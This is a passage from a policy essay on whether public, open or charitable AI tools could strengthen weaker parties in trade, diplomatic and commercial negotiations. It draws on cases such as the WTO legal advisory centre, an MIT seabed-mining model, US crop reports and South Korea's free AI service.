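In 2024, the Advisory Centre on WTO Law moved nine small economies into the cheapest of its three fee categories, which cut their fees by almost 40% (ACWL, 2024).

Eleven rich countries, including Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, have each given the centre at least $1 million. Developing countries also pay when they join. Rich members can't use the service, and ACWL's *Organisational Structure* says that board members promise not to take instructions from any government. These rules seem to work, since in its early years the centre helped countries bring six cases against the European Union even though several EU states were among its donors.

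*Developing Countries, Dispute Settlement, and the Advisory Centre on WTO Law* (Bown and McCulloch, 2009) examines what changed in the centre's first seven years. Developing countries filed 73 cases in the seven and a half years after it opened, down from 90 in the six and a half years before. Their share of all cases rose from 34% to 48%, but only because rich countries filed far fewer. Of the 17 countries that used the centre in a dispute, only Chad had never taken part in one before.

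The centre made more difference to countries that already knew the system. Thirteen used it to bring a case on their own, and eight of these had previously only joined cases alongside other countries. Eleven of the 13 had never taken a case of their own as far as a panel ruling, and seven of those 11 did so with the centre's help. Some may previously have dropped a strong case or accepted a poor settlement because they couldn't pay for the next stage.

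Countries also used the centre for smaller cases. Bown and McCulloch compared 11 disputes over anti-dumping duties, which are extra taxes on imports that a government says are unfairly cheap. The duties had reduced exporters' sales by an average of $1.9 million a year in the five cases that the centre handled, and by $20 million a year in the other six.

The smallest case was Bangladesh's complaint about an Indian duty that had ended battery exports worth $315,430 a year. The centre's maximum fee for Bangladesh was about $21,000 at the exchange rate it adopted in 2002. If the exporters made a 10% profit on those sales, regaining them would cover the fee in about eight months, while a $1 million legal bill would take more than 30 years to recover. The two countries settled without a panel ruling, so affordable lawyers can help a country negotiate even if they never argue before a panel.

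Eleven disputes are too few to prove much. Exporters with more at stake may prefer law firms they already know. The countries that began bringing cases alone may also have learned how from the cases they had joined earlier.

There is less evidence that the help wins cases. *Developing Country Success in WTO Disputes* found that legal aid and legal expertise didn't predict which developing countries won panel rulings. *Legal Capacity and Developing Country Performance in the Panel Stage* examined cases that ended in a ruling between 1980 and 2010. Countries with more efficient governments and better regulation won more often, but a larger delegation in Geneva or more experience of bringing cases made little difference.

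Legal help can be useful even if the success rate doesn't change. Suppose a country used to bring only its two strongest cases and won one. With cheaper lawyers it brings four and wins two. It still wins half its cases, but it has removed twice as many trade barriers.

The centre waits for governments to ask for help and can't approach exporters directly, so it can't help a country that doesn't know it has a case. Anti-dumping duties are easy to notice because a government announces them, but exporters may never find out that an obscure licensing rule is keeping their goods out. Bown and McCulloch warn that cheap litigation could make this problem worse. Private law firms sometimes look for violations to attract clients, but they have less reason to do so if the clients then take the case to a cheaper competitor. An AI system that monitored foreign regulations and trade figures might therefore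 help more than another discount on legal fees.

The centre is still busy, mostly with advice. ACWL (2026) reports that it gave 201 legal opinions to 36 countries in 2025, and that governments asked for its help in one new dispute. It has assisted in 74 disputes since it opened, about 20% of the total. Li (2026), in a doctoral thesis, finds that developing countries still take part at a much lower rate than rich ones.

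Legal help is also less useful than it used to be, because the WTO's appeals court has not functioned for years. A government that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing, because the appeal can't be heard. This weakens the position of any country that would turn to the law if negotiations failed, however good its lawyers are.

### A model that both sides could question

The Law of the Sea negotiations in the 1970s covered issues from fishing zones to minerals on the deep ocean floor. Parts of the Pacific floor are covered with small black nodules that contain nickel, manganese, cobalt and copper. Multinational Monitor (1981) reports that, under the draft treaty, a new United Nations agency called the Enterprise would run one mine for every mine that a private consortium developed. The Enterprise's profits would benefit developing countries, and companies would have to give it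 their mining technology.

The delegates also had to decide how much the companies would pay. Nobody had ever run such a mine, so nobody knew how profitable it would be. The mining companies had the best estimates, but they had a reason to understate the profits. Most delegates from developing countries had no independent way to check those estimates.

In 1978, a team at MIT published a computer model of a seabed mine. It estimated the mine's spending and income year by year and calculated the return on the investment. A delegate could see how a proposed fee would affect that return. Developing countries had good reason to be suspicious of the model because it came from the university's Sea Grant programme, which receives money from the US government.

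Roger Fisher and William Ury describe what happened next in their negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*. India, speaking for developing countries, wanted companies to pay $60 million for each site at the start. The United States wanted no initial fee. The model showed that India's fee would make mining almost impossible, because companies would have to pay it five years before they earned anything. If a company's money costs 15% a year, for example, $60 million paid five years early is equivalent to

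60 × 1.15^5 ≈ 121

or $121 million when the income begins. India's delegate agreed to reconsider. But the model also showed that companies could afford some initial fee. The American delegates, who had got most of their information from the mining companies, changed their position too.

Delegates probably came to trust the model partly because its results were inconvenient for both sides. They could also question the MIT team that built it at informal seminars, which Quaker and Methodist groups arranged away from the official sessions. Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the talks on finance, supported the model's use. Sebenius (1982) studied this and three other cases in *The computer as mediator*. He argues that a model can do some of a mediator's work if it appears independent and credible. Negotiators can use it to find deals that benefit everyone, and to change position because of new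 evidence instead of conceding to an opponent.

The negotiators reached a detailed agreement on payments and on how to fund the Enterprise. Sebenius (1984) analyses the agreement in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, but he had worked with the US delegation. The delegates might also have found a compromise without the model, and there was no second conference without one to use as a comparison.

The agreement didn't last. On 2 March 1981, as delegates gathered in New York for what many hoped would be the final session, the new Reagan administration announced that it wasn't ready to conclude the treaty. Richardson, who had led the US delegation under the previous president, recalls the consternation in *Law in the Making*. The United States later rejected the treaty, mainly because of its terms for seabed mining. Broadus and Hoagland noted the irony that the industry's economic prospects were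 getting much worse at the same time. In 1994, before anyone had begun commercial mining, governments dropped the detailed payment terms.

The model helped delegates with the factual question of how large a fee a mine could bear. It couldn't settle whether the ocean floor belonged to all humanity, or make a powerful country accept terms its new government disliked. Sebenius also found that models are less useful when the parties' values conflict.

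### Crop reports for everyone

A wheat farmer in Indiana in the 1850s could see how his own crop was doing but knew little about the harvest in other states. Large grain dealers had agents across the country, so if drought ruined the wheat elsewhere, a dealer could buy cheaply in Indiana before farmers realised their grain had become more valuable.

Public crop reports began partly as a way to protect farmers from better-informed buyers. *The Story of U.S. Agricultural Estimates* (1969), the US Department of Agriculture's own history, says many people believed that speculators were systematically fleecing farmers using information the farmers didn't have. This belief strengthened the campaign for a department of agriculture that would collect statistics. Campaigners also wanted figures to guide government policy, and the Civil War made the food supply a more urgent concern.

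Orange Judd, editor of the magazine *American Agriculturist*, asked readers in each town to choose someone with good judgement to report on local crops, and sent these volunteers forms to fill in. He published five monthly reports between May and September 1862. The new Department of Agriculture issued its first report in July 1863, using much the same method.

Taxpayers paid for the service, which was cheap because volunteers did much of the work. For its first 20 years, the department's statistical office ran on $10,000 to $20,000 a year. By 1920 it had about 175,000 volunteer reporters, according to *American Crop Reports*, a newspaper article from that year. The volunteers included grain and livestock buyers as well as farmers, and officials averaged each group's figures separately to check them against each other.

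The farmers' supporters were still dissatisfied after thirty years of reports. After farm prices collapsed in 1893, Senator William Peffer proposed four remedies, the first of which was better crop estimates. He argued that excessive trading encouraged exaggerated estimates of supply, which pushed down the prices farmers received.

The reports also gave a new advantage to anyone who saw them early. In 1905, the department dismissed an official for passing cotton figures to speculators before publication. It then set up a board to prepare the estimates and tightened security. By 1920, clerks added up the returns without knowing which state they came from. The field agents' final reports stayed locked up until the board met in a guarded room, and staff who speculated on crops faced heavy penalties.

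It is much harder to find out who gained. The statistics agency, now called the National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS), covers more than 120 crops and 45 livestock items, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NASS and U.S. Crop Production Forecasts*. Its users include farmers, agricultural businesses, researchers and policymakers, and NASS admits that the link between its services and their benefits isn't always clear. A review by C-FARE, an American council on food and farm economics, lists reducing inequalities in information among the reasons for governments to publish such data, but that doesn't show whether the reports have this effect.

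Crop prices often jump when the department publishes a major report, which suggests that even professional traders learn something from it. The reports must therefore reduce the advantage of having private estimates. But large dealers can combine the reports with information from their own agents and react within seconds.

A farmer can benefit from a public report without reading it if several local buyers read it, because once they all learn that wheat is scarce, they have to outbid each other. If only one buyer is within reach, that buyer may learn that wheat is scarce and still offer the old price. Public information is therefore likely to help farmers most where buyers already compete.

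### Two phone studies with opposite results

The best-known success is in Robert Jensen's *The Digital Provide* (2007), a study of fishers in Kerala, in southern India. Before mobile phones arrived, boats nearly always sold their catch on their home beach because crews at sea couldn't find out prices elsewhere. On the same morning, one beach could have too much fish while buyers a few miles away went home with none. About 5–8% of the catch went unsold and rotted.

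Phone coverage reached different parts of the coast at different times between 1997 and 2001, so Jensen could compare areas that had it with areas that didn't yet. Once fishers could call from their boats, many phoned several markets and landed their catch where the price was best. The waste almost disappeared, and prices on different beaches became much more similar. Fishers' profits rose by about 8% on average, while consumers paid about 4% less. The fishers bought the phones themselves, without subsidies.

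In *Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers* (2012), Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten report a randomised trial in 100 villages in the western Indian state of Maharashtra. They gave some farmers a free subscription to Reuters Market Light, a commercial service that texted crop prices and weather forecasts. Farmers said they used the information, and there was some evidence that it influenced where they sold their crops and how they sorted them by quality. But these changes were small, and the messages had no detectable effect on the average price farmers received. Few farmers in the area bought the service themselves, which is consistent with the trial's result.

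The results differ partly because the two studies had different comparison groups. Jensen compared fishers who could phone a market with fishers who couldn't. By the time of the farming trial, mobile phones were common and many farmers could already ask a trader or a neighbour about prices, so the messages added less to what they knew.

The fishers could also do more with the information than the farmers could. A boat has to land somewhere, and landing at the next beach may cost little more. Prices there could be very different that morning, and a fisher who chose the wrong beach might sell nothing. A farmer who hears of a better price in a distant town has to pay to transport the crop, which can cancel out the gain. Grain and onions also keep longer than fresh fish, so farmers had more time to find a buyer even without the service.

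In a later experiment in West Bengal, Sandip Mitra, Dilip Mookherjee and colleagues told potato farmers in randomly chosen villages what potatoes were selling for in wholesale markets (*Asymmetric Information and Middleman Margins*, 2018). The farmers couldn't sell in those markets directly and depended on local middlemen, who made large profits. The information didn't raise the average price farmers received, but it made their prices follow the wholesale price more closely, both up and down.

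The researchers explain this as the result of bargaining in which a farmer who turns down one middleman can fall back on selling to another outside the village. Farmers who know the wholesale price can see how much profit a middleman is making, but this doesn't give them a better alternative. In Kerala, fishermen could find another buyer by phone before their boat came in.

### Who can use free advice

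Two of these examples suggest that weaker parties can trust help paid for by stronger ones if they can see it go against the supplier's interests. The trade centre took on cases against its donors, and the MIT model showed that companies could pay more than the American delegates wanted them to. A delegation could test NegotiateCOP, the German-built assistant for climate talks, in the same way by asking it about issues on which Germany disagrees with poorer countries and comparing the answers with the original documents.

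The trade centre's experience also suggests that advice is of little use without officials who can act on it. Its clients mostly knew when to ask for help, and the countries that won more cases had more efficient governments. The centre tries to build this ability by taking in government lawyers for months at a time, and has trained 70 from 37 countries. An AI adviser could do more of the drafting than the centre's lawyers do, but an official would still have to persuade ministers to start a dispute with a larger trading partner.

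The potato experiment suggests a more discouraging outcome for small firms that sell to a single large customer. They are in a similar position to the potato farmers, and might learn from an AI adviser exactly how much profit the customer makes from their goods but still have to accept the same price. A supplier with several possible customers could use the adviser to compare offers before committing to one, much as the Kerala fishers used their phones.

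Help that everyone can use, such as the free tools for climate talks, may also benefit the stronger side. The trade centre avoids this by turning rich countries away, but anyone could read the crop reports, including the dealers farmers feared.

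## Would public or open provision of these tools work?

Public or open AI tools could probably give most weaker parties a competent adviser, but they wouldn't make them equal to rich opponents, because private data and the money to run AI on a huge scale are much harder to share. A small delegation could get a year of AI forecasting and negotiation help for around $10,000 in computing, so price is already a smaller obstacle than finding someone to use the tools well.

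People have proposed several kinds of provision, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

| Proposal | Gap it mainly closes | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|
| Open release of models and tools | Time and price | Developers who publish them and companies that host them |
| A publicly funded service | Price and some skill | A ministry, usually through private operators |
| Early access for legislatures, courts and journalists | Time | AI developers, under a law or contract |
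| A baseline agent for every citizen | Price and skill | A government or charity, through public or private suppliers |
| Charitable tools for diplomacy and very large groups | Time and skill | Foundations and non-profit developers |

### Releasing tools without the strongest models

An open release can mean publishing a model's trained parameters, or publishing the software, instructions and data that make a model useful for a particular job. The risks are very different. Publishing the parameters gives people access to everything the model can do, including any skill at hacking, and can't be undone, whereas a guide to negotiating leases is mostly useful for that one task.

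The playbook and the software may also be what weaker parties lack most. Sharp and colleagues point out that people with access to a model can still lack a working agent, because good supporting software is new, complicated and concentrated among a few providers. In forecasting, such software improved results by about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. A university that published an excellent negotiating agent could therefore help every town and trade union that already pays for an ordinary model, without giving anyone a new tool for cyberattacks.

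Open-weight models are useful despite their lag, especially to people in countries where the leading companies don't sell. Small users without the hardware or engineers to run one can rent access from a hosting company, but that company may control updates and could cut them off.

Strong parties can download free tools too. Even if they already have something as good, they can use the free tool to study opponents who rely on it. If thousands of small suppliers use the same public negotiating agent, a large retailer can run a copy, bargain with it 30,000 times and learn which opening offers and bluffs work best. The small haggling model that Liu and colleagues trained this way did much better against the seller it had practised on than against GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 was also a stronger opponent.

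Suppliers could make this harder by keeping their limits and instructions secret, switching between models, and requiring a person to approve any price below a certain level. The designers of a public agent would have to build in this kind of variety from the start, since most users wouldn't think of it.

Releasing AI tools openly does little about unequal access to private data unless the release includes data. A town negotiating its first data centre lease faces a company that may have signed fifty. If other towns published their leases, the town could see what the company has accepted elsewhere, much as American hospitals saved money once they could see what others paid. Companies often ask for confidentiality clauses, so towns would need to refuse these or get a law that overrides them. Publishing leases would help the town more than a slightly better model would, and it doesn't require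 AI, although AI makes fifty long contracts much easier to compare.

### South Korea's free service

South Korea plans to launch "AI for All", the largest public service described here, on 15 December (The Korea Herald, 2026, *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15*). Groups led by the telephone companies SK Telecom and KT and the internet company Kakao will offer general chatbots and agents connected to government systems. In September, the government said people would be able to reach the agents by messenger, phone call or text message and have them make reservations and payments (Nam, 2026, *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*). Phone calls could be important for people who have never used a chatbot.

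The government chose the three groups from six applicants and promised them 512 Nvidia B200 chips this year, according to Nam's *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (2026). The draft 2027 budget sets aside 250 billion won, including rent for about 2,000 B200s. An official told Seo that this would be enough for about 10 million users a day (*Science ministry to put 9.4 trillion won into AI next year*, 2026, in Korean). The budget works out to 25,000 won per daily user for the year, or about $18 at 1,400 won to the dollar.

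How much help can that pay for? In July, before the budget came out, Nam's *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (2026) worked out how many people a given number of chips could serve. According to Nvidia, one B200 can produce about 10,000 tokens a second with a medium-sized model. Nam assumed that demand at the busiest time would be six times the daily average. On the same assumptions, 2,000 chips serving 10 million people could give each of them

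(2,000 × 10,000 ÷ 10,000,000) ÷ 6 × 86,400 ≈ 29,000

tokens a day. That is plenty for dozens of ordinary questions. But if one rehearsal of a negotiation takes 20,000 tokens, someone who wanted 500 rehearsals would use up nearly a year's share. The true figure could be much lower, because some Korean companies are developing models several times larger than the one in Nvidia's test.

The service will probably be weaker than the best commercial models. The science minister told the cabinet that its technology would be almost 90% as good as some foreign paid services (AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026)), but the report doesn't mention a test behind the figure. At least half of its AI models must be Korean. Operators may use foreign models only for jobs that Korean ones struggle with, such as very difficult reasoning (Ahn's *"AI for All": beta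 in September, service in December* (2026, in Korean)).

These rules make more sense as industrial policy than as a way to give citizens the best advice. *Government pours 9.4 trillion won into AI* (Kim, 2026, in Korean) reports that businesses and academics want the government to go further and create early demand for Korean AI. The budget has similar priorities. It allocates 3.85 trillion won to 10,000 next-generation chips for building frontier models, about 15 times as much as it allocates to AI for All. If that effort succeeds, the public service could eventually run a much better model.

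The basic functions must be free and unlimited, but operators may charge for advanced ones or fund them with advertising. A negotiation agent could easily become a paid function, which would recreate the gap between cheap and expensive agents that the service is meant to remove. Advertising would be worse, because the operator of a shopper's agent shouldn't earn money from the shops the agent bargains with.

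A public service may also have a conflict of interest when its user is in a dispute with the state. For example, a farmer might ask the free agent how little she could accept for land that the government wants for a railway. The service will detect users' locations, and the president has suggested paying people a "data dividend" for records of how they use AI. The private operators will store the data and be responsible for it, while the government plans to monitor closely how they use it. Nothing in these plans shows that officials could read the farmer's conversation, but she would need a legal guarantee that they can't. Without one, people may avoid the service in disputes with the state, where they are weakest.

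Sharp and colleagues warn that guaranteeing access through a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition. Having three operators offers some protection against this. The Korean government is also considering replacing operators that attract very few users, on the theory that people will abandon a poor service. That should work for a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms badly, but it may not work for bargaining agents, since people with weaker agents in Anthropic's office market were about as satisfied as everyone else.

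South Korea also lends out computing power. Choi (2026), in *NIPA head: "AI for All" as an industrial platform* (in Korean), reports that the government will allocate 16,832 advanced chips in 2027 among companies developing Korean foundation models, national AI projects, and other users in industry, universities and research. About 10,500 are already in use. The agency in charge will favour applicants that have data and staff ready. It may take back chips from recipients whose use stays at or below 20% for the first two months and doesn't recover.

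That's a sensible way to avoid waste when the purpose is to train models, but it would be a bad way to support weaker negotiators. A town might need a lot of computing for three weeks before it signs a lease and almost none for the rest of the year, and it probably has no AI staff. A computing programme for bargaining would have to provide computing for short periods and people who know how to use it.

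Free forecasting is simpler to provide. Unlike the companies that already publish some forecasts, a public forecasting desk could take requests from towns, small firms and unions. It could publish the answers after a delay, so that others could check its record without learning a client's plans during a negotiation.

### A year of help for a small delegation

The table estimates how much AI a two-person delegation from a small country might use if it takes part in climate and trade talks all year. The token counts include both the model's input and its output. The table assumes a price of $10 per million tokens, but real prices vary a lot between models.

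| Task | Number per year | Tokens each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 1,900 | 200,000 | $3,800 |
| Documents summarised and compared | 5,000 | 40,000 | $2,000 |
| Negotiations rehearsed | 10,000 | 20,000 | $2,000 |
| Questions during talks | 10,000 | 10,000 | $1,000 |
| **Total** | | **880 million tokens altogether** | **$8,800** |

The 1,900 forecasts cover 1,000 questions, with ten runs for each of the 100 most important. They cost $2 each, slightly more than the best prize-winning bots spent per question in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament.

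The delegation also needs staff. An analyst to set up the tools and check their answers might cost $90,000 a year, and part-time technical and security support another $30,000. That brings the total to $128,800, of which AI is about 7%. If tokens cost ten times as much, the total would be $208,000, and staff would still be more than half of it.

With a smaller open-weight model, the computing could cost even less. At the speed in Nvidia's test, one B200 could produce 880 million tokens in about 24 hours. The Korean budget implies that such a chip costs at most 125 million won a year, or about $245 a day. A single user would never reach that speed, because it depends on serving many people at once, but a shared service for fifty delegations might reach a fraction of it.

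A rich party that employed 40 analysts at $150,000 each and used a thousand times as many tokens as the small delegation would spend $14.8 million, about 115 times as much. The objection that equal access to a model doesn't equalise spending on inference compute is therefore correct. Whether the extra spending wins better terms depends on how quickly the returns fall.

For one way of spending it, they fall very quickly. If the runs of a forecasting system make independent errors, the average error (measured by the Brier score) after n runs is

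a + v/n

where v is the error that comes from variation between runs and a is the error that remains however many runs there are. In the test of GPT-5.1 described earlier, the score was 0.152 for one run and 0.142 for ten. That gives v ≈ 0.011 and a ≈ 0.141. The small delegation's ten runs therefore get 90% of the possible improvement, and a rival that paid for a million runs would score 0.141 instead of 0.142.

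The rich party has better ways to spend its money. It can buy private data, train a model on its own past negotiations, or send analysts to find out what other countries will accept. It can also buy more tokens for deeper research on each question, which improves forecasts more than repetition does, up to a point. So the small delegation is close to its opponent in some respects and far behind in others. A donor with another $100,000 for this delegation should probably fund a second analyst before more computing.

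### Access for the people who check power

Legislatures, courts and journalists are supposed to limit what governments and companies can do, which would be harder if those governments and companies had much better AI than they did. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, argued that the legislature, the judiciary and investigative journalists should have frontier AI, not just the executive.

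She thinks these groups may be a more important check on concentrated power than the public as a whole. That makes the problem easier, because it is much simpler to give good tools to a few thousand people than to a whole country. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, an informal note that deliberately makes the optimistic case, adds that some tools work even if few people adopt them. A journalist with automated analysis of public records can expose a secret deal even if no readers use the tool. However, a tool that traces where claims come from provides many of its benefits only when most people trust it.

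Tokens for 1,000 legislative staff, judges' clerks and reporters would cost a modest $8.8 million a year if each person used as much AI as the small delegation. It would be harder to make sure that nobody can take the access away. In the United States, the government testers who get early access to new models are part of the executive, which the legislature is supposed to oversee. A parliament could lose its access in the middle of an investigation if it depends on an executive agency, or on the goodwill of an AI company it is investigating.

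A guarantee would therefore need to be written into law, with direct contracts between the legislature and at least two developers. It would also need to start when the executive begins using a model, because starting on the model's release date would preserve the executive's head start.

Journalists are a harder case because somebody has to decide who counts as one. A government that chose which newspapers got the best research tools would have a new way to reward friendly coverage. An independent body could instead set public criteria, or choose by lottery among qualified applicants when places are limited. Developers would reasonably worry about leaks if they gave an unreleased model to hundreds of newsrooms, but a hosted service would let reporters use it without holding a copy.

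Early access doesn't solve the problem of scale, since the executive could still run far more copies of the same model. Hadshar points out that even a billionaire can't hire people without limit, because people have different skills, may refuse the work and become hard to coordinate in large numbers. AI workers have fewer of these limits, so it is much easier to turn money into labour. One remedy is to link the legislature's AI budget to the executive's. If the legislature got $5 for AI for every $100 the executive spent on it, the legislature's budget for checking the executive would grow automatically as the executive expanded its AI workforce.

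Overseers also need information that no model can supply, such as a ministry's classified files or an AI company's internal test results. Unless a committee can demand those records, better tools will mostly help it analyse what the ministry or company has chosen to publish. Better tools also don't give the committee the courage to investigate, and a legislature whose majority supports the president may prefer not to know what an investigation would find.

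The informal note also concedes that it is risky to give influential people forecasting and scenario planning tools, which they could use to stay in power. Legislators negotiate with each other as well as with the executive, and a ruling party that got the tools through its committee chairs would have an advantage over the opposition. Opposition members should therefore get access on the same terms.

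### An agent for every citizen

Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, wants everyone to have a personal AI agent that bargains for them. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and its neighbours could make a deal that left both better off, without a regulator. In practice, finding everyone, agreeing on terms and enforcing them costs too much. Krier thinks agents could cut a $10,000 legal bill to pennies, so that 10,000 residents near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name a price for accepting more pollution.

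Governments or charities would pay for baseline agents so that poor people aren't left out, much as the state pays for public defenders in criminal trials. Krier suggests that the state could issue "agent vouchers" for people to spend with competing providers, like Sweden's school vouchers. The vouchers would be generous for voting, healthcare and legal representation, but wouldn't cover minor disputes, such as one over a parking space. Alternatively, Krier suggests, everyone could get an allowance of computing power to use as they liked.

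A list of approved uses might well leave out rent, wages and second-hand cars, which are the things most people negotiate over. A general allowance would cover them but cost more. A voucher of $100 a year for each of South Korea's roughly 52 million people would cost about $5.2 billion a year, nearly 30 times the draft budget for AI for All. At $10 per million tokens, each voucher would cover 500 practice negotiations of 20,000 tokens.

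South Korea has the closest thing to a baseline agent so far. It aims to turn its chatbot into an agent for every citizen from 2027, starting with tasks such as booking train tickets and finding public benefits. Helping people claim benefits is useful, but it involves dealing with an office that follows fixed rules, which is a different task from bargaining with a landlord who has a better agent.

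Krier expects the cost of baseline agents to approach zero over time and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an agent's value in a negotiation depends partly on the other side's agent, whereas a cheap phone is just as useful when somebody else buys an expensive one. If rich parties keep upgrading, a government that wants to preserve its citizens' bargaining power has to keep upgrading the agents it provides, even if last year's agent has become almost free.

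A government could aim for competence instead of equality. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that justice entitles every citizen to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others have more or better ones. One advantage of this standard is that officials could test for it. In Liang and Xu's experiment, only the weakest models often accepted contracts that lost money. The state could pay for a baseline agent only if it passed a similar test every few months. Such an agent would protect people from the worst deals, though probably not from slightly overpaying.

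Other weaknesses are harder to fix by setting a standard. Krier thinks competition will remove agents that serve their users badly, because people will switch. But as with the Korean service, users may not be able to tell when an agent is serving them badly, so independent testers would have to run the agents against each other and publish the results.

Platforms could also block the agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* notes that X's head of product threatened to ban people who experiment with some kinds of automated access, and that websites can get agent-blocking software for free. It proposes that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an authorised agent, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent specific harms. Without such a rule, a government could spend billions on agents that can't enter the largest markets.

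Finally, an agent can't give its user a better fallback if negotiations fail. Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer may sell pollution rights to a rich factory too cheaply because he needs the money now. It also matters who owns the rights to begin with, because the factory has to pay the farmer if it needs his permission to pollute, while he has to pay it to stop if it already has the right. Krier reasonably leaves the question of who owns the rights to democratic politics, but that means baseline agents can't replace cash support or legal protection.

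### Charity for the slowest markets

Forethought expects good coordination tools to reach diplomacy and very large groups late. A company that builds for diplomacy has few customers, because there are only about 200 national governments, and many of them buy software slowly. A very large group, such as a million scattered consumers, has plenty of potential users but nobody to sign a contract for them. In both cases, a charity could pay for a tool years before a company would find it worthwhile to build one.

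Some of this funding exists. Forethought says several projects from a 2025 fellowship on AI tools for reasoning are continuing, in several cases with support from the Future of Life Foundation (FLF). It also says it hopes everyone will have instant access to professional-quality political analysis. Governments fund similar tools as foreign aid, including the German apps for plastics and climate talks.

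The computing for a very large group may cost less than people fear. Suppose a charity wants to interview a million residents about a proposed treaty and find terms that most could accept. If each interview and its analysis takes 20,000 tokens, the bill at $10 per million is

1,000,000 × 20,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $200,000

or 20 cents per person. Finding a million willing people, checking that each is real and persuading a government to listen would cost far more. These are also the tasks that software companies have the least reason to take on, so a charity could make more difference there than by subsidising the AI.

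For diplomacy, the main danger is that the money runs out. A delegation that has reorganised its work around a free tool is worse off if the tool disappears in the middle of a five-year negotiation. A charity that can safely spend 4% of its endowment each year would need an endowment of about $3.2 million to cover one delegation's $128,800 annual cost permanently, or about $129 million to cover forty delegations. A shared team would be cheaper and would suit allied states that already negotiate together.

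Recipients also have to trust the donor. If a foundation funded by AI company founders offered free negotiation software to countries that are discussing how to regulate AI, those countries would be right to ask who can read what they type into it. The trade law centre took cases against its donors. A charity that provides software can't show its independence that way, but it can publish the software, let recipients run it on machines they control and give them a majority on its board.

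These tools could also help people who want to do harm. An AI mediator that lets a million consumers agree on a joint complaint could also let a million people coordinate harassment. A charity can choose its first users and watch how they use the tool, which is harder after an open release. It can also refuse to build features that mainly help people collude in secret. Misuse is a smaller problem in diplomacy, because a government that wants to deceive its neighbours probably already has people working on it.

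### Could weaker bargainers go first?

All these proposals are meant to shorten someone else's lead, but a more ambitious idea is to reverse it. Differential access means giving a dangerous capability to chosen defenders before other people can use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The same policy could, in principle, give small states and towns the newest negotiation tools some weeks before large companies get them.

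A head start works well in cybersecurity because a flaw that a hospital has fixed stays fixed when attackers get the model. A negotiator's head start usually ends when the other side catches up, unless the parties sign a deal in the meantime. Two months is only about 8% of a two-year negotiation, but it could still be valuable in the final round, or for reading a long draft treaty that stronger parties have had months to prepare.

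It is also harder to identify the weaker side in a bargain than to identify who is defending a hospital. A town may be much weaker than a data centre company but much stronger than the tenants in its public housing. A fixed list of eligible organisations would therefore get some cases badly wrong. Eligibility could instead be decided for each negotiation. For example, a party might qualify if the other side's annual revenue is at least ten times its own. A similar rule for states could use income and share of world trade, as the trade law centre does when it sets its fees.

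Such a programme doesn't have to weaken security much. Small states and towns would use the model through a hosted service, so the parameters would stay with the developer. The service could accept only work on forecasts, documents and negotiations, and use filters to block requests for help with hacking. It could verify users' identities and suspend anyone who tries to get around the filters. Some risk would remain, since Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. For the most dangerous models, a trusted team could run the queries and pass on only the answers, but clients would then have to reveal their negotiating positions to that team.

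Reserving computing power for eligible negotiators may be more useful than giving them a head start that ends after two months. A developer could give them a large free allowance for as long as their talks last. Providing fifty delegations with the tokens in the small delegation's budget would cost $440,000 a year, which is very little for a company that spends billions on chips. Governments could require this of any developer that offers early access to its large customers.

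Differential access might give a town an advantage over a retailer, but it could never give a regulator an advantage over the AI company it regulates, because the company's own staff would always have better access. The regulator might do better to ask for the company's test results as part of the bargain.

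## Could shared mediators and rules for negotiating agents make talks fairer?

A shared AI mediator can help both sides find terms they prefer to the deal they negotiated themselves, but it probably won't make up for one side's stronger bargaining position. Two parties that use the same AI model can still end up with very unequal shares, and people may offer less when they think an AI represents the other side. Shared mediators and rules for negotiating agents change how the talks work without changing who owns the AI tools.

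### How a mediated negotiation could work

Suppose the town and the data centre company have agreed on a rent but not on three other terms. An AI mediator privately asks each side what each term would be worth to them.

| Term | Effect on the town | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Noise limit at night | +$6 million | −$2 million |
| Cap on water use | +$5 million | −$8 million |
| Early start to building | −$1 million | +$4 million |

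The mediator then looks for a package that both sides would accept. It includes the noise limit and the early start, which create more value than they cost, and leaves out the water cap. With these terms, the town would gain $5 million and the company $2 million, so the mediator suggests cutting the rent by $1.5 million in total so that each gains $3.5 million. It sends both sides the proposal and its reasons. The town might answer that residents will accept an early start only if builders stay away at weekends. The mediator asks the company privately what that would cost and revises the package. Either side can still refuse and keep the original terms.

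But the mediator has only each side's word for these figures. The next table shows what happens if the company exaggerates the cost of the noise limit and the mediator splits the reported gains equally.

| Cost the company reports | Terms in the deal | Town gains | Company really gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million (the truth) | Noise limit and early start | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| $5 million | Noise limit and early start | $2 million | $5 million |
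| $7 million | Early start only | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

The company gains by exaggerating a little, but if it exaggerates too much, it loses a term that would have made it money. To judge how far to go, it needs to know roughly how much quiet nights are worth to the town. An AI tool could estimate that from council minutes and residents' complaints, but the town has no such records about the company. The side with better analysis can therefore still get a better deal, even with a neutral mediator.

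### A limit on every mediator

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no mediator can fully solve this problem. Their theorem is about a seller with one object and a possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the range and likelihood of the other's possible values. The two values are independent, and the ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile. The theorem shows that no set of rules can do all of these things:

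- make honesty each side's best strategy when the other side is honest
- ensure that nobody expects to lose by taking part
- work without money from outside
- produce a trade whenever the object is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

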